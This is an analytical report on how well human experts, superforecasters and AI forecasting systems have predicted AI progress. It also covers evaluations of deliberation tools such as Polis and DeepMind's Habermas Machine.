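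### The AI Digest survey

People who follow AI closely did better over one year. The website AI Digest asked its readers to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 responded. Most were early in their careers, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The research institute Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

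| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
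| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The starting values make some of the benchmark forecasts look bolder than they were, because OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. The organizers updated the survey's reference numbers after several weeks. Two of the five forecasts were almost exact and one was too high, a much better result than the tournament's. But the survey's task was also much easier, since participants had to predict one year ahead instead of almost three.

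The respondents were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. Most who explained their revenue forecasts seem to have assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8. The survey's starting figure was also several months out of date, but even with the right one, tripling in a year would have given $19.2 billion, still far too low. Respondents overestimated public concern, and a few expected a surge of worry about jobs and AI safety that didn't come.

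The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI's models crossed the threshold in all three areas. The average Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% every time.

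The 30% forecast was the worst miss, on a question that a government might well ask. A model could meet OpenAI's criteria for a "high" rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving real help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that the first was too difficult, and they were probably right, but they didn't expect the second, which is what happened. Specialists made a similar mistake in a separate Forecasting Research Institute study with 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to cross one important threshold before 2030, but the institute found that it had done so in early 2025.

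### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A policymaker is more likely to consult prominent experts than AI Digest's readers. The institute built its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to collect monthly forecasts from these experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The panel had 339 experts when the institute published the first results in November 2025, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) stress in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

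AI has already progressed faster in mathematics than the panel expected. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath's first three tiers by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected it to reach 90%. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised fourth tier, which is harder than the other three.

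LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) also surveyed 277 experts, between mid-August and mid-September 2025, about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Only one had been solved by the time of the survey. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the problems by 2040. A quarter put the chance below 30%. In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

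A 60% forecast for something that happens is fairly good, with a squared error of 0.16. The panel's mistake was about timing. If its 60% had built up at a constant rate until 2040, the chance of the event happening in the first fourteen months would have been only about 7%.

The panel's 2026 programming forecast was also too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the previous four best models had each solved one, so a few lucky problems would make a large difference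 to the percentage.

These early results overstate how wrong the panel has been. If experts expect AI to reach a milestone in 2030, we can tell that their date was too late as soon as AI reaches it, but we can't tell that their date was too early until 2030 has passed. The questions that resolve first are therefore mostly those where AI beat expectations, and forecasts about electricity use, drug discovery or driverless taxis may still turn out too high. This bias doesn't explain the error in the 2026 programming forecast, though, because that forecast covered only a year.

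LEAP's original paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. But the question had asked what LEAP's panelists would say in 2030 about which scenario had come true. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal argued that the answers mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel, and that respondents had probably misread the question. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that the main findings stood.

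The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, compares the panel's answers from spring 2026 with those from nine months earlier. Forecasters ranked AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while superforecasters' rose almost twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters also came to expect some milestones slightly earlier than experts did. Even these newer forecasts may have been cautious. Both groups expected the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, to reach about 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, but a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

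In the same report, the median date for AGI is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms all but the top tenth of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. That implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so without the assumption the experts' even-odds date would be several years later. This question, too, will resolve by what most panelists say.

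### A bias that forecasters could correct, or a subject that defeats them

If forecasters' main problem is a bias toward predicting slow change, they could learn to correct it, or the people who use their forecasts could adjust for it. But if AI progress breaks the historical patterns that forecasting skill depends on, no adjustment will help much, and a good record on other subjects is weak evidence that someone can forecast AI well.

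In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in hydrogen and carbon capture. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions and found no evidence of bias toward predicting progress that was too slow or too fast, and no obvious common cause behind the largest misses. However, some of the questions were about things like the number of research papers and the price of computer chips, which are closer to ordinary economic statistics than to measures of what AI can do.

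Forecasts of AI's abilities specifically have mostly erred by underestimating progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, cites earlier work by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt in which experts and superforecasters also underestimated scores on benchmarks, including MATH. The review adds that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI that outperforms humans at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year. One revision like that is just a response to news, but repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that forecasters may have moved too little at first.

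Underestimates of AI progress are hard to correct for because the size of the error varies between benchmarks. The AI Digest respondents expected Cybench scores to rise by 27 points, but the scores rose by 47. Multiplying all the respondents' expected gains by the same ratio, about 1.7, would have turned a nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast of 40% into one of about two-thirds, and raised the SWE-Bench Verified forecast above 100%.

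Forecasters seem to do better when they learn from AI's recent progress rather than its longer history. Superforecasters who looked at 75 years of disappointed hopes for AI used a base rate that was about to stop holding. Epoch AI thinks that respondents missed on Cybench partly because they didn't extend the recent trend. On this evidence, people who follow the field and take its recent speed seriously can correct much of the error in benchmark forecasts, at least for a year or so ahead. The panel's programming forecast shows that expertise alone isn't enough.

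The more pessimistic view is better supported for AI's effects on the world. Revenue grew faster than even a steep trend predicted, and there was hardly any trend for forecasting how much AI would help with biological weapons. Questions about such effects also matter most when deciding whether to delay or release a system. Sempere suspects that forecasters often fail to consider the possibility that turns out to be true about AI, in which case no method of weighing the possibilities they do consider would work. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to calibrate anyone on AGI.

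The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. It includes the question of whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five experts answered.

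## Tests of AI systems as forecasters

Hiring superforecasters to answer a new question can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars, while an AI forecaster takes minutes. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The system consulted 212 sources and put the chance at 7%, which took five minutes and cost $8. A competitor's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

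Nobody can score those answers before 2040. But researchers have scored AI forecasters on thousands of shorter-term questions, and the best systems are now about as accurate on them as the best people.

### How an AI forecaster works

The company Cassi AI built one of the most accurate systems. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe how the version of late 2025 worked:

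1. The system splits the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them. If the question is whether a company will list its shares by March, the sub-questions might cover its recent filings and how long such listings usually take.
2. A search service fetches current web pages.
3. The system throws out pages that are irrelevant or out of date.
4. Several language models (at that time OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5) each draft a forecast with reasons.
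5. Another language model reads the drafts and settles on a final probability.

If the question comes from a prediction platform, the system also compares its answer with the market price. When the two are far apart, a language model reconsiders the forecast. This last step improved Cassi's Brier score by almost 0.01. The company doesn't extremize the result or make similar adjustments, because it finds current models are already well calibrated.

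A good forecaster can also be much simpler. xAI tied with Cassi's system by giving an early version of its Grok 4.20 model the question, some search tools and a place to run code, then averaging eight of its forecasts. Elaborate designs have since become more valuable, at least in Metaculus's contests for AI forecasters, or bots. Metaculus enters its own bots, which use one standard prompt. The best of them came 2nd out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th out of 173 in spring 2026.

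### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark in which AI systems forecast events that haven't happened yet. Half of the 500 questions in each round are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents. The other half are market questions, copied from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One of these asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

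The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who each forecast once, in July 2024. Today's AI systems answer different questions, which may be easier or harder, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's squared error. Suppose the market price is 80%, a forecaster predicts 90%, and the event happens. The forecaster's squared error is 0.01 and the market's is 0.04, so the adjusted score is −0.03. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty statistically.

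In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, about 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked ahead of the superforecasters' median forecast, and the institute said it was the first AI model to do so.

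A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, in this direction, 41% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a fair-sized gap, because only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) recomputed the market scores as −0.022 for Cassi's system and −0.017 for the superforecasters, with a 95% confidence interval for each. Combining those intervals, Cassi's system could plausibly be between 0.029 better and 0.020 worse. The superforecasters' overall lead over the best AI systems was 0.017 in January, so the market results don't rule out a gap as large as the one that has supposedly closed.

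To show equality, the institute would have to specify a gap too small to matter and collect enough questions to rule out a larger one. Narrowing the uncertainty to 0.005 either way would take more than twenty times as many questions.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, objects to the comparison because the superforecasters worked mostly alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, although their normal method depends on discussion and updating. The ACE experiments also found that teams did better than individuals, so this objection has some force. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) adds that top human forecasters already use AI for research, which few could have done as effectively in 2024.

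The comparison also favors the humans in other ways. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Can Large Language Models Predict the Future* noted that the human score is for the median forecast of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member's, while many of the AI entries are single models. The markets may also have become harder to beat since 2024 because AI systems now trade on them. If so, an edge of 0.022 over today's prices takes more skill than the same edge would have taken in 2024.

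The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but does not appear to have published results from it by early December.

### How much of the accuracy comes from the market

ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A system could do well by repeating that price. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

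Dominus tested 527 entries with enough resolved market questions and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, including the superforecasters, who also saw the market price. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest to doing so. Parity on these questions therefore means that an AI system and a human crowd both improved slightly on a public price, by amounts too small to tell apart.

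The institute also ran its own simpler models on the same questions with and without the market price. Dominus reports the results on an index where higher is better and answering 50% every time scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. These models lacked the research tools of the best systems, so 51.5 is not a fair estimate of what Cassi's system could do without a price. Still, a laboratory that privately asks about its own unreleased model will have no market to consult.

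Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market trackers. Superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a rate cut in September 2025, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but on one question, forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064.

### Metaculus's contests between bots and professionals

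The Metaculus contests use a live human baseline, so they avoid most of these problems. A team of ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their track records, answers a random sample of the bots' questions. In spring 2026 the sample had 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose its team of ten bots by their results on other questions, so a bot couldn't make the team through lucky answers to the questions used to compare the two teams.

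For each question, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the bots say 60%, the professionals say 70% and the event happens, the score is about −15. Negative scores mean the professionals did better.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
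| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

Wilson (2026) published the newest result on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which implies roughly the interval in the table. That interval is wider than the one for spring, so the summer contest is weaker evidence of a tie than its score of −0.26 suggests. Metaculus warned against reading the spring result as a tie.

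Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that the professionals had led every contest "by a large margin", which was a fair description only until the middle of 2025. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 they gave it about 1% less.

Professionals have kept more of their lead over bots as individuals than as a team. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, but in summer only four did. The bots nearly caught up as a team because they gained more from pooling their forecasts. The professionals probably gained less because they could already see each other's forecasts and had less new information to combine. Adding more bots doesn't keep improving the team's score. In summer, the top ten bots scored −0.26 as a team, while all 274 together scored −12.08.

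This is better evidence than ForecastBench's July result because people and bots answered the same questions in the same weeks. On ordinary questions about events a few weeks or months ahead, a team of the best bots now does about as well as a team of excellent human forecasters, and either could be slightly ahead.

### How quickly the gap closed

AI forecasting has a clearer measured record of improvement than any other collective epistemic tool. On ForecastBench, a leading model released in October 2024 had an adjusted Brier score of 0.117, and the best entry a year later scored 0.102 (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues extended that trend and expected AI systems to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. Several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters by July. In the Metaculus contests, the gap between AI and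 human forecasters showed no clear trend for four quarters, then shrank from 20 points to about 1 within a year.

Forecasters mostly expected this to take longer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a February 2026 survey on when AI would beat the superforecasters' benchmark score. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. AI has matched the score but not clearly beaten it, so those dates could still prove right, though only the superforecasters' date looks likely to. Some superforecasters also thought an early AI win would mean little, because the benchmark has many data-heavy questions and tests so many systems that one might beat the score by luck.

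Better language models seem to have driven much of the improvement. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did before answering, and the version that reasoned more won in every pair. AI forecasters therefore tend to improve with AI in general, and a pause in developing new models would probably slow their progress too.

### How backtests leak answers

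Many developers use backtests instead of live contests, which can't be rerun and can take months to show whether a change helped. In a backtest, they ask the system about past events and try to restrict it to information from before the outcome.

The outcome can leak to the model through its training data or through a search engine, for example when a news site updates an old article but keeps the original date. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* notes that researchers have documented leakage in the approach Phan and colleagues used in a 2024 study.

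Even occasional leaks can matter when the gaps are this small. If the answers to one question in six leaked to a system with a Brier score of 0.102, its score would improve to about 0.085. That gain of 0.017 equals the superforecasters' lead in January 2026.

Some developers have built fixed offline collections of web pages so that a system can't find anything published later, but these can't remove what the model learned in training. In one of its backtests, FutureSearch found no sign that Claude Opus 5 had learned the outcomes. But the model's training ended closer to the events than that of some rivals, so it covered the news of spring 2026 better and the model could search more precisely. Comparing an old model with a new one can therefore overstate progress even when no answers have leaked.

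### Language models that review one another's forecasts

Human forecasters do better in teams, and *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested whether language models do too, using 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Each model in a group of three made a forecast, read all three forecasts and the reasons behind them, and then made a new one. The groups contained either three different models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5) or three copies of one model. Group members received either the same background information or different pieces of it.

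The table shows the log loss of each group's median forecast. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, so lower is better.

| Group | Information | Before review | After review | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Different pieces | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Different models | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Copies of one model | Different pieces | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
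| Copies of one model | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

Review improved accuracy by about 4% when the models were different but didn't help when they were copies of one model. That is consistent with how pooling works, because copies are likely to share the same errors. But the evidence is thin, because Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and none has a p-value below 0.0125, the threshold a standard correction would set. They also expected the models to gain by pooling separate facts, but the experiment couldn't test this because the background information didn't make forecasts more accurate in the first place.

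The experiment was itself a backtest, but any leaked information about outcomes would probably have improved the forecasts both before and after review, so leaks are less of a concern here than in a comparison with human forecasters.

In the "before" column, groups of different models were already ahead of groups of copies by 0.024 to 0.042, at least as much as review added. Mixing models would probably help a developer more than having them talk to each other, and be cheaper.

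### Questions about AI itself

Parity on short-term questions is weak evidence about how well AI forecasts rare or unprecedented events. The questions in the spring Metaculus contest all resolved by the end of May 2026. On half of ForecastBench's market questions, according to Dominus, the market already gave the event a probability of at most 5% or at least 95%. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks AI's great advantage is that it can research past cases exhaustively. For a question about Ethiopia, for example, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic. There are far fewer past cases to research when the question is whether a new kind of model will help someone cause a disaster.

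AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters have. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year at 5%. One low forecast proves little, and some experts see no special problem with forecasts about AI, but the example is consistent with most of the human errors, which were also underestimates.

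The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots may show part of the reason. It includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sound for most questions, and about two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring contest resolved "no". But the same habit misled superforecasters about AI progress in 2022.

Consulting several AI forecasters may not help much, because many of them use the same models. Metaculus surveyed bot makers after the spring contest, and the ten highest-placed outside respondents all used recent versions of GPT-5. Alexander asked two systems for the probability of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. But two systems that read similar news with similar models could easily agree on a wrong answer. Alexander, who hopes for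 such a treaty, decided that these systems were probably not good at this kind of question. An official who disliked a forecast could dismiss it for the same reason, and there is no track record on such treaties to prove the official wrong.

Someone deciding whether to delay a model also needs to know what the delay would change. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts there told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters on these questions. Even a good conditional forecast may not show whether one event causes the other, as with the mask mandates. An AI forecaster could in principle reduce this problem by working through all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no background conditions, which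 would be too many for a human team. The answer would still be wrong if the conditions left out something important.

Nobody can check such an answer against the real world, so the institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game about building civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision, and play on many times to see how much difference the change makes.

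## Experiments on deliberation and the software that supports it

Researchers who study deliberation measure what participants learned, how their opinions changed, whether they endorse the group's statement, how well that statement reflects minority views, and whether people who weren't there accept the process as legitimate. They use these measures because questions of value, unlike forecasts, can't be checked against events.

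These measures are all imperfect substitutes for a right answer. People may change their minds to fit in rather than because they heard a good argument, and a group may endorse a statement only because it is too vague to reject. Developers of AI mediators have concentrated on endorsement, which is easy to measure, and their experimental results are strongest there.

### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they study and discuss a subject. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes deliberative polls on drug-resistant germs, held in six middle-income countries. Participants received written and video briefings on the pros and cons of each proposal. Over two days, they spent about ten hours alternating between discussions in groups of 8 to 10 and sessions where at least two experts answered the groups'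 questions. A control group took the final survey without deliberating.

The control group matters because opinions also change for other reasons. Suppose support for a ban on selling antibiotics without a prescription rises from 50% to 65% among participants, but also rises from 50% to 55% in the control group because of a news story. The deliberative event then accounts for 10 of the 15 points. This design still can't show which part of the event changed opinions, since people who only read the briefing might have moved just as far.

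In those six countries, software moderated the small groups, managing the queue of speakers, nudging people who hadn't spoken, stepping in when someone was rude, and moving the group through the agenda. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which participants rated discussions on the same platform about as highly as discussions with human moderators. The ratings recorded participants' own impressions, such as whether they had learned a lot about people unlike themselves, and did not test what they knew. But if software can do this job adequately, organizers can run many more groups for the same money.

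Specialists disagree about how deliberation generally affects opinions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the research on citizens' assemblies as mixed, with some evidence that assemblies can make opinions more alike or more polarized, and decisions better or worse. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) read the research more favorably and think assemblies can reduce polarization and produce well-reasoned recommendations. Neither group is neutral, since Tessler and Bakker's team was introducing an AI mediator and Chwalisz's organization, DemocracyNext, promotes assemblies.

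### How Polis finds agreement

Participants in Polis vote on short statements and never reply to one another. The program records their votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most cells are empty because few people vote on everything, so the program fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out most people who cast fewer than seven votes.

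The program then compresses the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together. It divides the map into two to five opinion groups, choosing the number that best separates people who vote differently.

To find common ground, Polis estimates how likely each group is to agree with a statement. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the estimate for one group as

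(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

The program multiplies these estimates across all the groups to get the statement's consensus score. The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at 50% when a statement has no votes and keep one or two early votes from pushing it to 0% or 100%.

Suppose a conversation has two groups, with 48 people in one and 18 in the other, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Total agreeing | Consensus score |
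|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 40 of 48, so 41/50 = 0.82 | 9 of 18, so 10/20 = 0.50 | 49 | 0.41 |
| Statement B | 34 of 48, so 35/50 = 0.70 | 13 of 18, so 14/20 = 0.70 | 47 | 0.49 |

Statement A has more supporters, but B has the higher score because the smaller group counts as much as the larger one. A group can also nearly veto a statement. If the group's estimate is 0.1, the score can't be higher than 0.1, however popular the statement is with everyone else.

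*Community by Design (2025)* calls this score "largely ad hoc", though its aim is crucial. Other reasonable scores, such as a statement's support in the least favorable group, would give different results. A statement with estimates of 0.95 and 0.55 beats statement B on the Polis score (0.52 to 0.49) but loses to it on support in the least favorable group (0.55 to 0.70).

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text (2026)* tested whether ambiguous statements win more support across groups, measured by the support of the less favorable group. They did not win significantly more in any of the four Polis datasets studied. Four conversations are a small sample, but the result suggests that people from opposing groups can agree on something definite.

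### How much of a Polis result comes from the software and the organizers

The consensus score depends on how Polis divides people into groups. If it had treated the 66 people in the example as one group, A would have scored 50/68, or 0.74, and B 48/68, or 0.71, so A would have ranked first.

That is a practical problem because the groups aren't very stable. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analyzed 119 Polis conversations with about 6.9 million votes and could not reproduce the reported groups from the published data. Polis recalculates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, but the published files keep only the final state. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed, usually upward, in 42 of the 112 conversations where the comparison was possible.

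Gelauff doesn't consider the recalculated groups more correct than the originals. But an official who reads that the public "divides into two camps" should know that another run of much the same method might have produced four. The program also only tries divisions into two or more groups, even where opinion isn't really divided.

The order in which people see statements matters too. In open-ended conversations, where organizers admit nearly all the statements that participants submit, the median participant voted on only 15% of those available. Polis is meant to show people popular statements more often. If two equally divisive statements have ten votes each, one that everyone supports gets 121 times the priority of one that everyone opposes. A programming error switched off this weighting from March 2025 to July 2026, so conversations in those months worked differently from the published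 method.

Organizers also write the opening statements, typically about 23, and decide which of the participants' statements to admit. In the median open-ended conversation, they rejected 30% of those submitted. Organizers could use this power to censor, but Gelauff's data suggest that they removed confusing statements more often than unpopular ones. Statements they removed after people had voted on them had drawn more passes than comparable statements, but not significantly more disagreement.

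A typical Polis participant spends about four minutes voting, which is unlikely to teach anyone much about a difficult subject, and fewer than one in ten demonstrably comes back. Small and colleagues say that Polis has built "shared understanding" and cite its use by researchers, journalists and governments, but that use isn't experimental evidence. Polis is better understood as a survey in which respondents write most of the questions.

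Even as a survey, Polis may not summarize opinion as well as other methods. In *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, Venkat (2024) ran a randomized trial comparing Polis's summary with those of two newer algorithms. Gelauff reports that participants felt better represented by an algorithm from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, than by Polis.

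### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator that writes a statement on behalf of a group. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach agreement through reasoned discussion. Tessler and colleagues tested it mostly on groups of five, in rounds of about 15 minutes:

1. Each person spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
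2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots in a ranked-choice election.
4. The group sees the drafts that did best and ranks them for real. Each person then writes a private criticism of the winner.
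5. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the group ranks those. Finally, everyone chooses between the best original statement and the best revision.

The simulated election raised endorsement more than anything else did, according to the developers' 2026 assessment. In 2024, the small model trained to predict people's rankings outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger general-purpose model, so asking an ordinary chatbot for a compromise might not produce the same results.

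The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK, but each of the main findings comes from a much smaller number.

| Experiment | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine against human mediators | 439 | People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time |
| Original statement against revision | 1,692 | People preferred the revision 64% to 68% of the time |
| Revision with or without the group's criticisms | 245 | People preferred revisions that used the criticisms |
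| Reading one another's opinions, with no mediator | 372 | Agreement within groups did not change |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | Agreement within groups increased |

The researchers chose the human mediators at random from ordinary participants, gave them some training and promised them a bonus for each statement their group preferred. The mediators' groups had no chance to criticize and improve the statements. The machine therefore beat motivated amateurs by a modest margin. Its statements were also longer, at 126 words to 105, and length affected the ratings, but people still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

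The evidence on fairness is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, outside judges rated the machine's statements higher for perceived fairness. In the detailed results, the 155 judges rated those statements clearer and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but their ratings showed no statistically significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

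### Whether people's views moved

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. A group split four to one scores 60 points, and one split three to two scores 20. Groups gained about 8 points on average after using the machine. In a group of five, one person changing sides usually adds 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one person changing sides in about one in five discussions. In the first of three batches of groups, the share of groups in complete agreement rose from 23% to 39%.

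Agreement didn't increase in the groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. The paper's summary calls this a direct exchange of views, but the members never talked to each other. The experiment shows that the machine increased agreement more than exchanging written opinions did. It doesn't show whether the machine would do better than a conversation among five people. In an exploratory analysis, views also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure, rather than the AI, may explain some of the effect.

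The side that started with more support grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the smaller side grew in 20% to 26%. To check whether the machine favored the majority, the researchers used a language model to place each opinion and group statement on a scale from one side of the question to the other, then calculated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the statements. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36 in the revisions.

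Criticism evidently gave dissenters more say. But this method measures only which side a statement takes, and the measurement is rough. The model's placement of opinions correlated at 0.64 with people's ratings of their own positions. Even a statement placed correctly on the scale could leave out the minority's best argument.

For the virtual assembly, the researchers recruited 200 people representative of the UK by age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population, from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, and from 42% to 57% for encouraging national pride. Views on Brexit didn't change. The shifts didn't all favor the same political side, and the researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused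 them.

Although it was called an assembly, the event was less thorough than an ordinary citizens' assembly. Members heard no experts, had no phase for gathering facts, and spent three hours on nine subjects, while an ordinary assembly spends weeks on one. The machine doesn't check facts either, so if a group shares a false belief, it may produce a well-written statement of that belief.

### Objections to the machine

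*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that the design reflects a narrow idea of democracy, one that overvalues agreement, confines participation to a private space, and reduces people's role to producing and rating opinions. In ordinary deliberation, someone might give way because another person answered their objection. Participants using the machine don't have to answer each other, because a model calculates which wording each person is likely to accept.

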